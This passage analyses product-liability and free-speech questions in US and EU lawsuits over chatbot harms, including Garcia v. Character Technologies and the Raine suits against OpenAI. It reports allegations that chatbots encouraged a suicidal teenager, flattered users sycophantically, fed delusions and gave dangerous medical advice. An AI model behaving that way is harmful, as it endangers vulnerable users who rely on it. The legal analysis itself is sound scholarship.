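A claimant who sues over a defective product argues that a company designed the chatbot badly and that the design hurt somebody. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the words legally belong to the developer, the deployer or nobody. She also doesn't have to prove what any employee knew about a particular sentence, which has been the hardest part of most defamation claims against chatbot companies.

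In return she must prove that the chatbot is a product, that a defect in it caused the harm, and that product law compensates that kind of harm. Families of people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots easily meet the last requirement, but companies contest the others. The last requirement is the main obstacle for Dr Osei, who has lost patients and reputation.

### What makes a design defective

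Product liability developed in cases about bottles, cars and power tools. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory with a crack, which lawyers call a manufacturing defect, and explodes, the manufacturer is strictly liable to the person it injures, however good its inspections were. An accusation invented by a chatbot resembles a manufacturing defect, since no developer wants its chatbot to make things up. But treating it as one would make developers liable for every bad output regardless of care, and Judge Cason refused to impose that kind of liability on OpenAI in *Walters*. Claimants have mostly argued instead that the chatbot's design is defective.

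A design defect is a flaw that every unit of a product shares. Most American courts identify one by weighing the design's risks against its usefulness. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product law, requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk without ruining the product, and that the product was not reasonably safe without that alternative.

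The law is more favorable to claimants in California, where they have filed most of the suits against OpenAI. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's highest court held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. Walters lost partly because he had no expert to answer OpenAI's. Under *Barker*, much of that burden would have fallen on the company.

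*Barker* also lets a claimant win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Florida Supreme Court preferred that test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to make claimants prove an alternative design. The test is awkward for chatbots because people have not had long to form expectations about them. California judges apply it only to products that jurors can assess from everyday experience.

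Suppose a teenager tells a companion chatbot that he wants to die. The developer could have trained it to drop the role play and give him a crisis line, alert a parent, or end the conversation. Each choice has drawbacks. Ending the conversation may leave him worse off if the chatbot is his only confidant, and parents will ignore alerts they get whenever their child discusses a sad novel. Jurors would need expert help to weigh these options. But software makes it easier for the claimant to prove that a safer design was feasible, because the company usually has an earlier or later version that behaved differently. OpenAI's account of the more cautious version that put off the Tumbler Ridge killer may help the company on causation, but a claimant could quote it as proof of feasibility.

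A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The claimant must show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. A maker that can reasonably remove a danger is supposed to do so, not just warn about it. The usual notice that a chatbot makes mistakes concerns accuracy, so it is little use against a complaint that the chatbot made a teenager dependent on it. The notice does not protect Dr Osei, who never sees it and could not avoid the harm by heeding it.

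### The mushroom book

The main precedent against treating words as products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked wild mushrooms, relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit held that the paper and binding of a book are a product but the ideas and expression in it are not. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check whether its authors are right.

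Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products after pilots relied on faulty ones and crashed. The judges distinguished those cases by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book on how to use a compass. They also suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

A chatbot can be compared to either the compass or the book. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by a Chinese woman's parents, who say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the epilepsy medication that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports another suit, in which a pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI could argue that the woman and the pastor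 read bad advice, as the mushroom pickers in *Winter* did. The claimants could argue that ChatGPT was a tool that worked out the wrong answer from the personal details it was given. The comparison to a compass seems stronger for a personal dosing schedule than for a general explanation of epilepsy. The publisher in *Winter* could also attribute the advice to an author, whereas OpenAI usually has no one else to attribute it to.

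### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida was the first to apply this distinction to a chatbot in detail, in her order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* The order sets out the allegations of Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III died at 14. Conway had to accept the allegations as true because the defendants had moved to dismiss.

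Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to "Characters", chatbots that play celebrities, teachers or fictional figures. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company after leaving Google, where they had built LaMDA, a language model that Google refused to release to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The Characters stuttered and wrote "Uhm", displayed the moving dots that mean somebody is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for children twelve and over.

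Sewell began using it in April 2023. He talked mostly to Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, in conversations that became romantic and sexual, and also to one that described itself as a licensed therapist. Within months he had left his school basketball team and was spending more time alone in his room. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the Characters. His parents took him to a real therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it and asked the Character what it would say if he came home to it right away. It encouraged him, and he took his own life moments later.

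The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Florida has no fixed definition of a product, so Conway looked at how other courts had ruled. Courts had refused to treat video games as products when claimants said the games had inspired killings, and they had split over social media. In 2023 a California state judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge there treated some of the alleged defects in platforms' features as comparable to defects in physical goods. Conway also relied on a 2022 Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver said the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case held that the app was a product because the complaint was about its design, not any idea in it.

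Conway divided Garcia's complaints in the same way, into content (the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide) and design (the missing age check, the lack of a way to report problems, the humanlike mannerisms and the absence of a setting to exclude indecent material). She held that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from "ideas or expressions within the app". Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the ruling as rejecting the defence that software is not a tangible good.

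The line between design and expression is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. Conway reasoned that even if the conversations harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects. The same could be said of every sentence a chatbot writes. An age check is clearly a matter of design, since it works the same way whatever the Characters say. But a written stutter is both a product of the design and part of the text. A complaint that the Character should have answered a suicidal boy differently looks like a complaint about content unless fine-tuning counts as design. If a judge accepted that it does, very little would still count as expression.

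The defendants also argued that they owed Sewell no duty. American courts rarely hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had custody of that person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody had custody of Sewell. Conway instead relied on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it must take care. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers. A claim that the company had deceived users into thinking the Characters were real also survived. Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* explains that Garcia had not alleged conduct outrageous enough to support it. Conway also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.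 Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, expected the ruling to bring more suits. Goldman thought early wins like this one might prove to be false hope, or claimants' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Garcia (2025) also testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, where she objected to a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

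### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia sued Google too, and her theory matters to any developer whose model ends up inside another company's chatbot. The maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and the combination was defective. Ordinary collaboration is not enough, and Conway cited a 2006 ruling that a firm was not liable merely because it had worked with the car maker Saturn on designing seats.

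Conway held that Google would not be liable just because Character Technologies had used technology resembling LaMDA, which Google had described publicly. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google Cloud's specialised chips. Conway thought that this much involvement, if proved, could make Google liable for the finished product.

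She also let Garcia proceed with her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. Google employees had written reports about the dangers of LaMDA, which could be evidence that Google knew a defective product was reaching the public. Garcia emphasised the two companies' close ties. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced that Google would pay $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to its model, and Google rehired both founders. A Google spokesperson told Law360 that the companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app.

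The allegation about chips seems the weaker part of the theory, because renting out computing power is a little like selling electricity to a factory. The claim is much more serious if Google built the underlying model, because Garcia traces the danger to that model's humanlike manner. The developer that rents a standard model to Dr Osei's rival is closer to the firm that made the car seats. An injured patient would have to prove that the model itself was defective. A developer whose engineers helped the clinic tune the model would be closer to Google as Garcia described it.

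In early January 2026, news organisations reported that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. The companies did not publish the terms. No jury heard the case, and the ruling that remains is one trial judge's reading of a complaint, made before any evidence was presented and not reviewed on appeal.

### Raine and the coordinated suits against OpenAI

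Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines say that ChatGPT cut Adam off from the people who loved him and became his "suicide coach".

In their complaint, they blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he was using. They say it stored what he had confided, agreed with him too readily, imitated human sympathy and kept the conversation going. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ever ending a conversation, and that OpenAI had instructed the model to refuse requests for copyrighted text but only to take extra care with requests about suicide. The copyright comparison is a clever way to prove that a feasible alternative design existed,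 because OpenAI would already have had the means to refuse. But unlike refusing to reproduce a novel, refusing to talk to a desperate teenager might do harm.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also blamed his misuse of ChatGPT, since its terms forbid people under 18 from using it without a parent's consent.

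None of these defences is decisive. In California a design need only be a substantial factor in the harm, so an earlier illness does not defeat the claim. Misuse excuses a manufacturer only if the misuse was unforeseeable, and OpenAI could easily foresee that teenagers would use ChatGPT without asking their parents. A jury could still reduce the award for the user's share of the fault. The hundred referrals suggest that the software detected the danger a hundred times and that the conversation went on. OpenAI's best argument is probably that nobody can show the user would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently.

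Seven more suits followed in November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) quotes the claimants' lawyers as saying that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning that it flattered and agreed with users. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one of these suits, in which the family of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, says that the upgrade to GPT-4o caused his mental illness. If ChatGPT was safer before the upgrade, the family could point to the older version as an alternative design.

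On 30 January 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the California state courts to coordinate such cases, over the objection of one claimant's lawyer. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts thirteen, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve. Coordinated cases stay separate but share a judge for discovery and common legal issues. The order titled them *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

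The new case in that headline concerns Mathias Habib, who was 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed the suit with another firm, says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. On that account, OpenAI could not rely on earlier risk factors, as it does against the Raines. But *Winter* is a bigger obstacle to his father's case than to the Raines'. The father alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led his son into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. Blaming philosophical ideas for a death is close to what courts refused to allow in the cases about books and games. The father's lawyers stress that OpenAI's safeguards for minors were inadequate and that it designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement.

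Two other October suits concern adults who survived. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both say that months of conversations with ChatGPT left them with psychosis. An adult claimant cannot blame a missing age check, so their cases depend more on how the model responded.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, and Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge in the eight new suits is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app and its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. This theory avoids the disputes over whether a chatbot is a product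 and who its speaker is, because the misleading statements would be OpenAI's own advertising.

| Suits | Stage in early December 2026 | Ruling on whether the chatbot is a product |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* (Florida, federal) | Settled | Yes, for claims about design, on a motion to dismiss |
| *Raine* and the other coordinated cases (California) | Before one San Francisco judge | None reported |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg (California, federal) | Going ahead | None reported |
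| Florida State University shooting (Florida, federal) | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits | None reported |
| Florida and eight other states | Filed in June and October 2026 | None reported |

The Soelberg case comes closest to looking like a ruling for the claimants, but the judge decided only that the suit need not stop for a parallel case in state court. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate says that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked for the suit to be stopped because of the state case. On 13 April 2026 Judge Seeborg, who also decided *Bouck* and *Suddeth*, let it continue because the state case would not resolve every claim (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

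No judge had yet been reported to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. According to Law360's summary, OpenAI says in the Florida State University suits that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one". California judges may be slow to decide. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge held that alleging that the Uber app is a product was enough at the start of a case, and left the proof for later. She also noted that written trial court rulings set no precedent.

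Whether a chatbot is a product or a service matters less than the arguments over it suggest, because a company that provides a service must still take reasonable care. A family that lost on this question could continue with its negligence claim, but it would no longer have the benefit of *Barker* and would itself have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The Hangzhou court called the chatbot app a service and made Liang prove fault.

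### Brown's proposal for defamation

Nina Brown, who teaches communications law at Syracuse University, argued in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) that courts should use product liability for defamation by chatbots. Defamation law looks for fault in a human being's state of mind, she reasons, and a sentence produced by a model has no such state of mind behind it. She would instead have plaintiffs sue over the design that made the false accusation likely.

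Dr Osei's lawyer might propose that the assistant say nothing about a named doctor's disciplinary record unless a page it has retrieved supports the claim. In California the developer would then have to prove that the benefits of its existing design outweighed the risk. It could argue that the proposed rule would sometimes keep true warnings about dangerous doctors from patients, though patients can look those up with the licensing board. It would not matter that Dr Osei never used the chatbot. Conway cites a 1976 case about a Caterpillar machine in which Florida's highest court extended strict liability to injured bystanders, as courts elsewhere had already done.

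Volokh's theory of negligent design would lead to much the same trial, but he keeps it inside libel law. Brown would move the claim out of libel law, but product liability covers only injury to people and property. Under the Restatement, a claimant can recover lost income only when it results from such an injury. Dr Osei's damaged reputation and loss of patients are not injuries to a person or property.

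Courts have a good reason for excluding most financial losses from product liability. If a machine fails to work, the buyer can rely on the sales contract, and product law would upset what the parties agreed. This reason does not apply to Dr Osei, who bought nothing and has no contract. A better reason for the exclusion is that reputation already has its own law, which legislatures and courts have adjusted over a long period to protect speech. If Walters could have sued for the same injury by calling ChatGPT a defective product, Georgia's rule that he had to request a correction before seeking punitive damages would have been pointless.

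Public figures would gain little from Brown's approach. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court did not let a famous preacher avoid the actual malice rule by suing over emotional distress, and it would probably not let Starbuck avoid it by suing over a product. A false accusation also seems to be the kind of expression that Conway put outside product law. A court would have to change two established rules to accept Brown's proposal, which a legislature could do more easily.

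### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU has legislated on whether a chatbot is a product, a question American judges have been avoiding. Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products lists software as a product, and this includes AI systems according to its recitals (the explanations that precede the rules). Member states must apply it to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Chatbots change constantly, so courts will have to decide when a new version of an old chatbot becomes a new product.

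The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of e-books, from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, and the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. European judges will therefore face their own version of Conway's problem, because a chatbot is a software product that provides information.

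A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Judges must consider how people will foreseeably use it, the needs of the group it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to go on learning after its release. The claimant does not have to prove fault. She must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several presumptions help her:

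- If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect or a causal link is likely gets the benefit of a presumption.

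The company can rebut each of them, but they would still make a great difference in a case like *Raine*, where the company holds the prompts, the safety tests and the training records.

Two other rules fit chatbots better than the old law did. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it released the product, but not if the defect came from an update to software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market, becomes its manufacturer. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model to act as a therapist would probably qualify, because it has changed the model's purpose and added a risk that the developer may not have assessed. A clinic that writes a system prompt telling a rented model to book appointments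 probably would not. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work at all. The Raines' claim would qualify, as would Hill's and Works's if doctors confirmed the diagnoses. Damage to reputation is not covered, and under the recitals, purely economic loss, infringements of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. If the accusation made Dr Osei clinically depressed, she might try to claim for the depression, but not for the patients who went elsewhere. The publishers who sued Google in Munich could not use the directive, since only human beings can claim under it.

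In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover fault-based claims under national law, which can include claims for harm that the product directive leaves out. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claimant whose reputation has been harmed must still rely on national law, such as the German rules on interferers.

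### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would make AI systems products under federal law. People could sue a developer in federal court for a defective design or a failure to warn, and a developer could not use its terms of service to waive their rights. A deployer would be liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill's definition of harm is much wider than the EU's and includes psychological anguish and injury to reputation. That definition would remove the main obstacle to Brown's proposal, but the constitutional rules on defamation would still apply because Congress cannot change them by statute.

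The bill has not become law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a year later, senators from both parties were still pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, chiefly because they worried about cyberattacks by AI agents.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, has a similar emphasis. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The accusation against Dr Osei was unintended and she is a third party, but a court would have to decide whether writing a false sentence counts as an "action" the way breaking into somebody's computer does.

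## Free speech as a defence

Even if Congress declared chatbots to be products, a company could still argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot wrote. The amendment restrains governments, but it also applies to private lawsuits, because in *New York Times v. Sullivan* the Supreme Court treated a state court's award of damages as an act of the state. A company can therefore raise the same defence against a family suing over a suicide as against a regulator.

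American courts have often accepted this defence in suits over books and records. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. An exception for incitement covers only words that are intended and likely to produce immediate lawless action, and songs rarely meet that test. Character Technologies relied on this line of cases when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the company's claim that courts have "consistently" dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech blamed for a minor's suicide.

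Courts have not always accepted free speech as a defence when words lead to physical harm. In *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey for a radio contest forced another driver off the road and killed him. California's highest court upheld the verdict against the station, reasoning that a physical injury is not excused because words caused it.

### Claiming the words and disowning them

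A company that defends a chatbot's words as its own free speech undermines its claim to Section 230 immunity, which covers only words provided by someone else. TikTok faced this conflict in *Anderson*. Eight weeks before that ruling, the Supreme Court had said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform can express itself by choosing and arranging other people's posts. The Third Circuit relied on this when it refused TikTok immunity.

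A company can raise both defences, since the federal rules of procedure let a defendant plead inconsistent ones. Whether a judge will believe both depends on where the chatbot's words came from.

If the clinic's assistant had quoted a patient's forum post about Dr Osei, the two defences would be fairly consistent with each other. The clinic could say that the patient wrote the words and that the clinic chose to pass them on. Booksellers likewise don't write the books they sell, and the First Amendment still protects them. *Anderson* is the main case against combining the defences this way.

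The clinic cannot combine Section 230 with a free speech defence when the chatbot invented the accusation, because Section 230 only covers content from another author. The clinic could still call the sentence its own expression, but it would then be admitting that it published the accusation, which is one of the things Dr Osei has to prove.

A company can raise a free speech defence without claiming the chatbot's words as its own, by relying on its users' right to read them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask in writing before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda to them. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. By analogy, a chatbot company could argue that people are entitled to read an answer whoever its author is. This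 argument is consistent with a Section 230 defence but cannot help establish one, because a right to read an answer does not show that someone other than the company provided it.

### Whose speech it might be

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson are inclined to think that the First Amendment protects AI output. In their introduction, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, they accept that programs have no constitutional rights. They rely first on the rights of the creators, who decide what a model should be willing to discuss and in what tone. They give more weight to the rights of users to listen and to use the output in their own speech. Lemley and Henderson also argued, as described earlier, that Section 230 does not cover invented text. The two positions are compatible, since the Constitution may protect a newspaper's article without making the newspaper immune from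 liability for it.

*AI & Freedom of Speech* (2026) traces the emphasis on users to papers that Toni Massaro and Helen Norton published in 2016 and 2017, before modern chatbots. Those papers drew on the value of speech to listeners and on distrust of government suppression.

Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that a chatbot's answers are not protected speech, because protected speech requires somebody with rights to be communicating, and nobody is when a chatbot answers a question. A developer builds a general-purpose model to produce almost any idea, including many that the developer has never considered or would reject, so an answer does not carry the developer's message. The user doesn't express the answer either, just as a student doesn't express what a librarian tells him. Salib would still give chatbots some protection, comparing them to tools such as loudspeakers, which help people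 to speak and which the government may regulate more easily than speech itself, but not without limit.

Salib's account fits the accusation against Dr Osei very well, since nobody at the developer or the clinic had any such thought about her. It fits less well where a developer has trained a model deliberately. If a company's raters prefer balanced answers about abortion, that balance is an editorial choice, and a law requiring different answers would override that choice. The argument from users' rights remains available even for the accusation. Salib can answer that the propaganda in *Lamont* had human authors with something to say, whereas the accusation has no speaker. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson can answer that the reader learns just as much either way. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a right to listen applies when nobody is speaking, which the Supreme Court has never had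 to decide.

*Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) takes a middle position. It accepts that AI is not human, but argues that restricting AI may still raise serious First Amendment issues if the restriction affects human speakers or readers. The next question is what kind of restriction it is. Courts are most suspicious of rules that target a point of view, less suspicious of rules that target a whole subject regardless of viewpoint, and least suspicious of rules that do neither. In practice, Sunstein's position is closer to Volokh's than to Salib's, because nearly every rule about chatbots affects somebody who reads their output. The advantage of this approach is that a judge can apply it without first deciding what a chatbot is.

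Both sides also argue from consequences. The digital-rights group EFF warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise prefers protecting output to letting the government decide which answers AI may give. Salib, by contrast, worries that if output were fully protected, a law against models that help people make biological weapons would have to pass the strictest constitutional test. EFF's example is a strong objection to denying all protection but a weaker one to Salib's position, since a ban on criticism of the president would probably fail even the less strict test he accepts.

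### What Judge Conway decided

Character Technologies compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The Supreme Court had protected video games in 2011 because, like books and plays, they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Judge Conway was unpersuaded, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, as quoted by Courthouse News. She wrote that the decision depended on how Character.AI resembled protected media, not merely on whether it did. Her objection has some force, because a human writes the characters' lines in an ordinary video game.

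Akin's title goes further than the order. Conway said she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she never held that it was not speech, and a fuller record might have changed her mind. She also ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", as a report carried by the Free Speech Center notes. That ruling is in tension with her declining to say that the output was speech.

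The two sides disagreed about whether speech requires intent. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), under which courts ask whether someone intended to convey a particular message. A language model has no intentions in the human sense, so in her view its output fails the test. Character Technologies replied that its chatbots produce "pure speech", so courts need not ask about intent. The company had the better reading of *Johnson*, a case about flag burning. Courts ask about intent there because burning something is usually not expression, but nobody has to prove that a printed sentence was meant to convey a message. This does not settle the dispute, because Garcia's underlying claim was that text without an author is not speech.

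TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported Garcia with an analogy to copyright, which does not protect works without a human author. The analogy is weak because copyright rewards authors, while one reason for protecting speech is to keep information available to readers. For example, the First Amendment protects people who publish facts, even though nobody can hold copyright in a bare fact. The clinic also argued that a judge needs evidence about how the system works before deciding, which is close to the approach Conway took.

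The free-speech group FIRE supported the company's request for an early appeal. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway had presumed the output was not expressive and had overlooked other people whose rights were at stake. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling unfortunate for similar reasons. FIRE was right that an appeal court should consider the question, but the case settled before one could answer it.

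### Google's opinions in Munich

German law, by contrast, weighs freedom of expression against reputation in each case. Once the Munich judges had decided that the text of the AI Overviews was Google's own, they had to consider whether Google was entitled to express it.

In paragraph 63 of LG München I (2026), the court accepts that a foreign company like Google can in principle rely on the German constitution's guarantee of free expression, although some early reports said that Google had no free-speech protection at all. The judges gave the guarantee little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion that the publishers used dubious practices, and that opinion did not express any person's conviction. They regarded the overviews mainly as a business activity, and only secondarily, if at all, as a contribution to public debate.

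The judges add in paragraph 64 that an opinion deserves less protection when it rests on false facts, as this one did. That would probably have decided the point against a newspaper too, so their remarks about algorithms matter less to the result than they first seem to. Those remarks are also open to criticism, because newspapers are businesses too, and because the judges weighed Google's interest in expressing an opinion but not its users' interest in reading one, which the German constitution also protects.

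Holding Google liable for the text without fully treating it as Google's opinion looks harsh, but it can reasonably be defended. Responsibility depends on control over the system, while opinions get special protection for the sake of the people who hold them. Similarly, employers are often liable for what their staff say without sharing the staff's views.

Freedom of expression won Google one small point. In paragraph 91, the judges gave it as their reason for not forbidding the conclusion about dishonest subscription sales that readers might have drawn for themselves. They reasoned that a speaker cannot be expected to foresee and reject every such conclusion. They applied this rule to machine-written text without suggesting that its origin made any difference.

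### The Florida State University suits

Joshi sued OpenAI for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason. OpenAI's main defence, that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, is partly about causation. It also has constitutional weight because courts are very reluctant to punish people for publishing true facts. A widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, Law360 reports.

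The closest precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that the hired killer had followed. The First Amendment did not protect the book because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. Without that concession, the families would have had a much harder case. Nobody alleges that anyone at OpenAI wanted to help Ikner, so *Rice* favors OpenAI more than it first appears to. But ChatGPT wrote its answers for one man whose earlier messages it had stored, while the manual went to anyone who bought it, and a jury might find that difference relevant to whether OpenAI was careless.

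No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, and the federal judge may never reach the constitutional question. OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, and judges prefer to decide cases on non-constitutional grounds when they can.

### Which claims it would affect

Defamation law would change least if chatbot output counted as protected speech. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks that AI output probably has broad protection but that the existing exceptions, including defamation, still apply. The fault a claimant must prove already reflects the constitutional limits, so Dr Osei would have to show at least negligence whether or not the assistant's sentence was protected.

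Denying First Amendment protection to chatbot output could change more. Starbuck has to prove actual malice because the First Amendment protects people who make honest mistakes about public figures. If a chatbot's output is not speech, Google could lose the benefit of that rule, and a state could perhaps make it strictly liable. That would achieve Ayres and Balkin's result and go further, through a different legal argument. Salib's weaker protection might prevent this. Google still has a reason to want courts to treat output as speech, even though it must then answer for defamation.

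The defence matters most for negligence claims over true or fictional words that caused harm, because these claims have no built-in constitutional limits comparable to the fault rules in defamation. A verdict that a chatbot should have answered a suicidal user differently would impose liability for the content of its answer. Free speech does not always protect even human speakers in such cases. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and the state's highest court rejected her free-speech defence in 2019. In 2014, however, Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, while upholding the ban on assisting it. A companion chatbot that romanticised death in general would probably have a better defence than one that urged a particular person to act.

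Claims for failure to warn are less vulnerable to a free speech defence because they ask the company to add a true statement without changing the chatbot's answers. Design claims vary. One based on a missing age check raises few speech problems, but the order Garcia sought worried Character Technologies because it would have changed how the chatbots talked to everyone else. AEI describes the company's argument that such an order would violate its users' right to receive speech. Claims about deceptive advertising, like those of the state attorneys general, are the safest, since false commercial claims have no protection.

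### Rules about how a chatbot must respond

A statute is easier to test on free speech grounds than a verdict, because it tells every company in advance what to do, while a verdict applies to one company after the harm. American courts generally ask whether a rule depends on the content of the speech. If it does, the government must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work, a test called strict scrutiny. If it doesn't, the government needs only an important reason and a reasonable fit between that reason and the rule. The table applies these tests to rules for companion chatbots, assuming that their output counts as speech.

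| Rule | What it controls | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Check ages before allowing sexual role play | Who gets access | Middle test, which the Supreme Court applied to pornography sites in 2025 |
| Limit the length of a session | A feature, whatever the text says | Middle test |
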